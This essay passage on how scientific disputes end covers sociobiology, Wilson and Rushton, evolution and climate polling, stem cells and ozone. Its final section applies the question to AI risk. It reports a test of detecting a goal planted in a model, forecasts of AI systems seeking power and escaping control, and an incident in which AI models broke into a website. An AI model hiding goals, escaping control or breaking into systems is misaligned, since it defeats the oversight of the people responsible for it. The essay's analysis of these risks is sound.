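Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that Shwed and Bearman had treated every citation as agreement and a lack of citations as disagreement. Scientists also cite papers to attack them, so two camps that attacked each other in every article would be densely linked, and the method could count their dispute as consensus. Two groups might also ignore each other only because they work on different parts of a problem. The method is therefore best used alongside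 some reading of the papers. It also measures agreement whether or not it was coerced, so it might have shown a strong consensus in Soviet biology after 1948.

### Whether opponents have to die first

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die, not because it convinces them. If he was right, a dispute should last about as long as the careers of the people in it.

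In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether older scientists were slower to accept that species evolve. They studied 67 British scientists who were adults when Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, comparing each man's age with when, if ever, he accepted evolution. Older scientists were somewhat more likely to hold out, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation. Most of the scientists accepted evolution within about ten years, but biologists went on disputing Darwin's explanation for it, natural selection, well into the twentieth century.

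The evidence for Planck's claim is stronger in everyday research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared 3,076 of their narrow subfields with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more. The collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by around 5 per cent, though that increase could be due to chance.

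The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier research, and were especially likely to write highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. But fewer outsiders came in where the dead star's close collaborators controlled funding or publication.

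This is careful evidence that eminent people shape what others work on. It is weaker evidence about how disputes end, because Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, not changes of opinion, and most of these subfields had no major dispute. They also warn against applying the results to sciences that are organized differently. Taken with the study of Darwin's contemporaries, the results suggest that scientists can accept a powerful idea within their own lifetimes, but that lesser questions may go unasked until someone feels free to raise them.

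### Sociobiology after 2000

Stephen Jay Gould died in 2002, and Richard Lewontin and Edward O. Wilson both died in 2021. By then the part of their dispute about animals had mostly ended. Kin selection, the idea that a gene can spread by making an animal help its relatives, is standard in textbooks on animal behaviour. When Wilson argued in 2010 that it explained little about how insect societies evolved, 137 biologists, including former allies of his, signed a rebuttal in *Nature*. This time the dispute did not involve accusations about gas chambers.

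The dispute over humans is harder to judge, partly because the field's name has changed. In 1997 the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology* became *Evolution and Human Behavior*, and most adaptationists who study the mind now call their subject evolutionary psychology. They have a scientific reason for the new name as well as a tactical one. Many sociobiologists asked whether a behaviour gives people more children today, while evolutionary psychologists look for mental traits that would have helped people in the past. They count a taste for sugar as an adaptation because it was useful when food was scarce, even though it is harmful now.

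Some evolutionary psychologists think they have won. Costello and Thomas (2024), in *The Scientific Revolution of Evolutionary Psychology*, answered a rival who had counted papers in a psychology database and found 2.31 with a socio-cultural approach for every evolutionary one. His search for words beginning with "cultur" had also picked up papers on laboratory cell cultures. With better search terms, Costello and Thomas found a ratio of 1.78. Both kinds of research had grown at similar rates since 1975. In their own figures, the ratio may still be rising slightly, which one would not expect during a revolution. They reply that the quality of findings matters more than the number of papers, which is true, but they offer only selected examples of that quality.

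Surveys show how far the field has persuaded its neighbours. Horowitz, Yaworsky and Kickham (2014), in *Whither the blank slate?*, found 155 sociological theorists about evenly divided over whether evolutionary reasoning applies to a range of human tendencies. They were least receptive on differences between the sexes, and their politics helped to predict their answers. For *Anthropology's Science Wars* (2019), the same three researchers surveyed anthropologists at American universities with doctoral programmes, 301 of whom gave usable answers. These are the shares who agreed and disagreed with four of the statements:

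| Statement | All | Biological anthropologists | Cultural anthropologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary biology contributes significantly to explaining human cultures | 57% / 23% | 77% / 8% | 41% / 38% |
| Evolution gave people a taste for fat and sugar | 65% / 17% | 83% / 7% | 58% / 22% |
| Men evolved a desire for more sexual variety than women | 31% / 38% | 45% / 28% | 24% / 45% |
| Chagnon's link between violence and having more children is credible | 38% / 31% | 64% / 11% | 26% / 47% |

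In a survey, even most cultural anthropologists accepted the evolutionary explanation of a sweet tooth, which no political programme depends on. They were much less willing to accept evolutionary explanations of sex or violence. Politics may be the reason, but those explanations are also harder to test. Only 19 per cent of those invited responded, so the results are rough.

The evolutionary psychologists David Buss and William von Hippel suspected that social psychologists resist their field for political reasons. They surveyed 335 social psychologists, as described in *Do social psychologists have an ideological aversion to evolutionary psychology?* (Jarrett, 2018). Nearly all accepted that humans had evolved, but they were split on whether evolutionary theory applies to human psychology. Many thought it would be bad if certain findings about sex differences became widely known, a concern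 about misuse that gives the suspicion some support. But 95 per cent of the sample were on the left, so differences between left and right can explain little of the split, and the statistical link between politics and scientific views was small. *Quantifying common criticisms of evolutionary psychology* also found only a weak tendency for liberals to criticize the field more.

*Scholars who believe nurture trumps nature* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a survey of more than 600 scholars in 22 disciplines that found two camps. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and political scientists gave more weight to genes, while sociologists, most anthropologists and nearly all the humanities gave more to the environment. Both camps agreed that genes and environment interact, but they still disagreed about which matters more. On gender identity, for example, an evolutionary social scientist thought genes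 "somewhat more important", while a literary scholar accepted that biology plays a role but denied that it predominates. They may never settle this, because the share attributable to genes, like heritability, isn't fixed but depends on how much people's environments vary.

Evolutionary researchers also disagree among themselves. *What do evolutionary researchers believe about human psychology and behavior?* (2023) reports a 2020 survey of 581 of them. Nearly all thought that the environment people grow up in substantially shapes them and that sexual selection had produced some psychological differences between men and women. About three-fifths thought the mind consists of specialized modules, and two-fifths thought that selection between groups had played a substantial role in human evolution. According to the Population Studies Center's *Biggest Survey to Date of Evolutionary Researchers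 Shows What They Believe* (2023), psychologists were more likely than anthropologists to believe in modules.

*Evolutionary scholars worry political trends are impeding progress in evolutionary psychology* (Ellwood, 2022) reports that the same project's organizers found optimism about the field's prospects in 2010 but concluded ten years later that progress had levelled off. Many respondents blamed the growing influence of the left in universities. They were describing their own critics, so their answers are better evidence of how researchers in the field feel than of why progress slowed. The second sample also contained more professors and fewer students, and students may be more hopeful.

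The field has won the argument about animals, and among psychologists it has become one respectable approach among several. Its claims are also more modest than those of Wilson, who expected the social sciences to become branches of biology. But some in the field still make sweeping claims. Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind* contrasts careful work in support of limited claims with "Pop EP", which offers the public grand theories of human nature. Sociology and cultural anthropology remain divided, and the dispute continues there under a new name.

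### Wilson's letters to Rushton

Within weeks of Wilson's death, people were arguing about him again. An essay in *Scientific American* criticized his legacy, and 35 people signed a letter defending him. In February 2022, historians published letters he had given to the Library of Congress.

*Ideology as Biology*, by the historians Mark Borrello and David Sepkoski in The New York Review of Books, describes Wilson's correspondence between 1987 and 1994 with J. Philippe Rushton, a Canadian psychologist who argued that races differ genetically in intelligence. Rushton had borrowed a model that Wilson helped to develop. It contrasts species that have many offspring and give them little care, such as many insects, with species that have few and give them a great deal of care, such as elephants. Rushton applied the model to human races and placed Black people nearer the end with many offspring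 and little care, and Wilson urged him to "press ahead!"

When Rushton submitted the idea to a journal, Wilson, one of the referees, called it "a brilliant paper". Another referee pointed out that biologists had built the model to compare species in different conditions, so it could not explain differences between human populations. The journal rejected the paper. Wilson had declined to sponsor a similar article for the National Academy of Sciences, explaining that Gould and Lewontin would use it to call him a racist.

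Bert Hölldobler, who wrote several books with Wilson, defended him in Skeptic. He conceded that the referee's report was "a serious misjudgment", but thought Wilson had seen Rushton as a fellow victim of left-wing attacks and had not read his work closely. He also recalled Lewontin telling him in 1976 that all means were justified in a political battle. This is weak evidence, because it is a friend's memory of a conversation 46 years earlier. Lewontin had died the year before Hölldobler published it and could not respond. The E.O. Wilson Biodiversity Foundation (2022) sided with the critics on the main point and rejected Wilson's support for Rushton.

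The letters are much better evidence about Wilson than anything his critics had in 1975, when Lewontin, one of those critics, told a student newspaper that Wilson's chief point was that people are all alike. They are also a little relevant to his science, because they show that he failed to notice, or chose to overlook, a plain misuse of his own model. His word on human differences therefore deserves less trust. But the case for kin selection and the case against his guesses about sex roles never depended on his word.

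Wu's *Ideology and Politics of E. O. Wilson's Serious Science* (2022), published in Science for the People's magazine, treats the argument as one between left and right. Wu was surprised that *New Left Review* had published a partial defence of Wilson. The New York Review of Books calls the decades before the letters "an uneasy truce". In McMullin's terms, the two sides had abandoned the dispute, moving on to other subjects without answering the questions that divided them. Because those questions were still open, a box of letters could revive the dispute.

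### Evolution and climate change in the polls

Well over a century ago, biologists stopped arguing about whether humans evolved, but the American public took much longer to accept that they did. The political scientist Jon Miller and colleagues combined surveys from 1985 to 2020 and found that acceptance and rejection were in "a statistical dead heat" for the first 25 years, according to Lab Manager. Acceptance then rose and was the majority view by 2016.

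Miller and colleagues attribute the rise in acceptance of evolution mainly to education, especially college science courses, and to a decline in religious fundamentalism. Some opponents also changed their minds. Among the most fundamentalist Americans, acceptance rose from 8 per cent in 1988 to 32 per cent in 2019. New fossil discoveries don't explain the timing of the rise, because the evidence was already strong.

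Over part of the same period, the parties moved apart. The National Center for Science Education, citing Pew, reports that 54 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats accepted human evolution in 2009, and that this 10-point gap had grown to 24 points by 2013. In 2019, 34 per cent of conservative Republicans accepted evolution, compared with 83 per cent of liberal Democrats, according to the Institute for Social Research's *Study: Evolution now accepted by majority of Americans*. Those two groups are the extremes, so the 49-point gap between them overstates the difference between ordinary supporters. People switching parties could also widen the gap even if nobody changed their mind about evolution. Still, a dispute can be subsiding in the country as a whole while people's views on it become a better predictor of how they vote.

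Climate change is a starker case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, wrote in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it said people had likely caused most of the recent warming. It raised that to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal.

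In 1997 nearly half of Democrats and a similar share of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Climate scientists grew more certain over those years, so a lack of evidence cannot explain why the parties diverged. Anyone who judged the science by the public dispute would have wrongly concluded that the case for global warming was getting weaker.

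### How the stem cell dispute faded

In 1998 researchers in Wisconsin first grew stem cells from human embryos. These cells can turn into any tissue, so scientists hoped to use them to treat diseases such as Parkinson's. But obtaining them destroyed the embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on stem cells that already existed. John Kerry campaigned against the limit in 2004, and that year Californians voted to spend 3 billion dollars on stem cell research.

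Much of this dispute was about values, but part of it was factual. Opponents of using embryos said that cells from adults would work just as well, but most specialists doubted it. Then in 2006 the Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. A year later, his team and the Wisconsin researchers did the same with human cells. Bush's supporters claimed vindication, while many scientists answered that nobody could have made or checked the new cells without first studying embryonic ones, and both claims had some merit.

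President Obama lifted the limit on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2009. A lawsuit against the funding lasted until the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2013, but by then few voters were paying attention. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the research was morally acceptable rose from 52 per cent in 2002 to around 60 per cent a decade later. That rise is too small to explain why the issue almost disappeared from national campaigns. More likely, politicians lost interest once scientists had another source of stem cells. Nobody had settled whether it is wrong to destroy an embryo, so the dispute could return.

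### What helps a dispute to end

Scientists are more likely to agree when they can repeat a test and get the same answer whatever their politics. The Laetrile trial gave cancer doctors such a test. Climate scientists can repeat their measurements too, but that did not stop the political parties from dividing over climate change.

The dispute over the ozone layer is a useful comparison. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The industry disputed this for over a decade. In 1987 measurements from aircraft flown into the ozone hole over Antarctica showed that ozone fell sharply just where chlorine compounds from CFCs rose. The next year DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, and the US Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve a treaty limiting them.

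The disputes over ozone depletion and climate change both involved invisible gases, profitable products and good measurements, but their remedies differed. A few companies made CFCs and could sell substitutes, so accepting the finding about ozone committed people to little. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and many Republicans thought that accepting the finding about climate meant accepting taxes and regulation they opposed. People accept a finding more easily when it isn't tied to a single expensive policy.

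Whether a dispute subsides also depends on how useful it is to political parties. The dispute over stem cells faded when neither party had much to gain from it, whereas the dispute over climate change still helps both parties raise money and win votes.

| Dispute | Could researchers repeat a decisive test? | Did accepting the finding mean accepting one costly policy? | Is it still politically useful? | Ended among specialists? | Ended among the American public? |
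|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and ozone | Yes | No, after substitutes | Little | Yes | Mostly |
| Climate change | Yes | Many people thought so | Very | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | Yes | No | Somewhat | Yes | Slowly ending |
| Embryonic stem cells | For the factual part | Less so after 2007 | Little | For the factual part | Mostly faded |
| Evolution of human behaviour | For some claims | No, though critics feared it | Somewhat | Partly | No |

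These cases suggest the conditions but cannot prove them, since anyone who knows how a dispute ended can find a reason for it. They are also famous, and famous disputes are a biased sample. Suppose that of 1,000 scientific disputes, 950 end within five years and 50 last for decades. If historians write about 5 of the short ones and 40 of the long ones, 89 per cent of the disputes they cover will be long, compared with 5 per cent of all disputes. Someone who has read about Wilson, Jensen and Chagnon will therefore expect scientific disputes to be longer, nastier and more political than most are. To find out how long disputes usually last, researchers would need to list them when they begin, before anyone knows which will become famous.

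### When the dispute over AI risk might end

Evidence could resolve parts of the AI risk argument. One premise is that training sometimes gives systems goals their developers did not intend and cannot reliably detect. Researchers can test how well such goals can be detected by planting one in a system and asking others to find it. In 2025 Anthropic ran this test with four teams. Three found the goal, and the fourth, which had no access to the system's internal workings or training data, did not. Other laboratories can repeat such tests on newer systems, and a sceptic and a worried researcher would count the successes the same way. They might still disagree about whether a goal planted on purpose resembles one that arises by accident.

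The forecast that some systems will seek power and permanently escape control is much harder to settle, because although a catastrophe would confirm it, a year without one is only weak evidence against it. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that if it is dangerous, there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 82 per cent if AI is dangerous and 100 per cent if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, ten such years should lower their belief that AI is dangerous only from 50 to 45 per cent. If the danger grows as systems become more capable, early years without a catastrophe should lower it even less.

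AI incidents could change people's minds faster, but they have not had the effect that the flights over Antarctica did. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some people saw the incident as a warning of worse to come, and others as a badly secured test. To make incidents more decisive, the two sides would have to say beforehand which events would change their minds. Worried and sceptical forecasters tried this in 2023, but even one of their best questions was expected to narrow their disagreement only slightly.

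It is also unclear whose agreement would count. Climate science has an official panel and a recognizable profession. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025. It said that experts differ greatly on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Researchers who specialize in the danger tend to have feared it before they began studying it, and many people who build AI systems own shares in the companies that develop them.

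The political conditions are getting worse. The remedies in the news include a treaty, a pause and a ban, which give people who dislike large government programmes a motive to doubt the danger. Advocates could weaken that link by also promoting more modest measures, such as outside testing and better security, which people might support even if they think catastrophe is unlikely. But AI companies have become very valuable, and members of Congress have begun to campaign on the issue. Neither party has yet made belief in the danger a test of loyalty, though that may change.

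A technical advance could end the dispute, as Yamanaka's cells did for embryonic stem cells. If researchers found a reliable way to read a system's goals, the premise that those goals are undetectable would become false, and much of the case for a pause would no longer hold. The two sides would still disagree about whether safety researchers had removed a serious danger or there had never been one.

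The millennium bug led to a similar dispute. Many computers stored years as two digits, and programmers warned that on 1 January 2000 they would mistake the year for 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax, and others that the repairs had worked. The two sides could at least compare countries, and those that had spent little also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries relied less on old computers and benefited from work done elsewhere. Even this rough comparison would be impossible with AI, because a system that escaped control in a careless country would also endanger careful ones.
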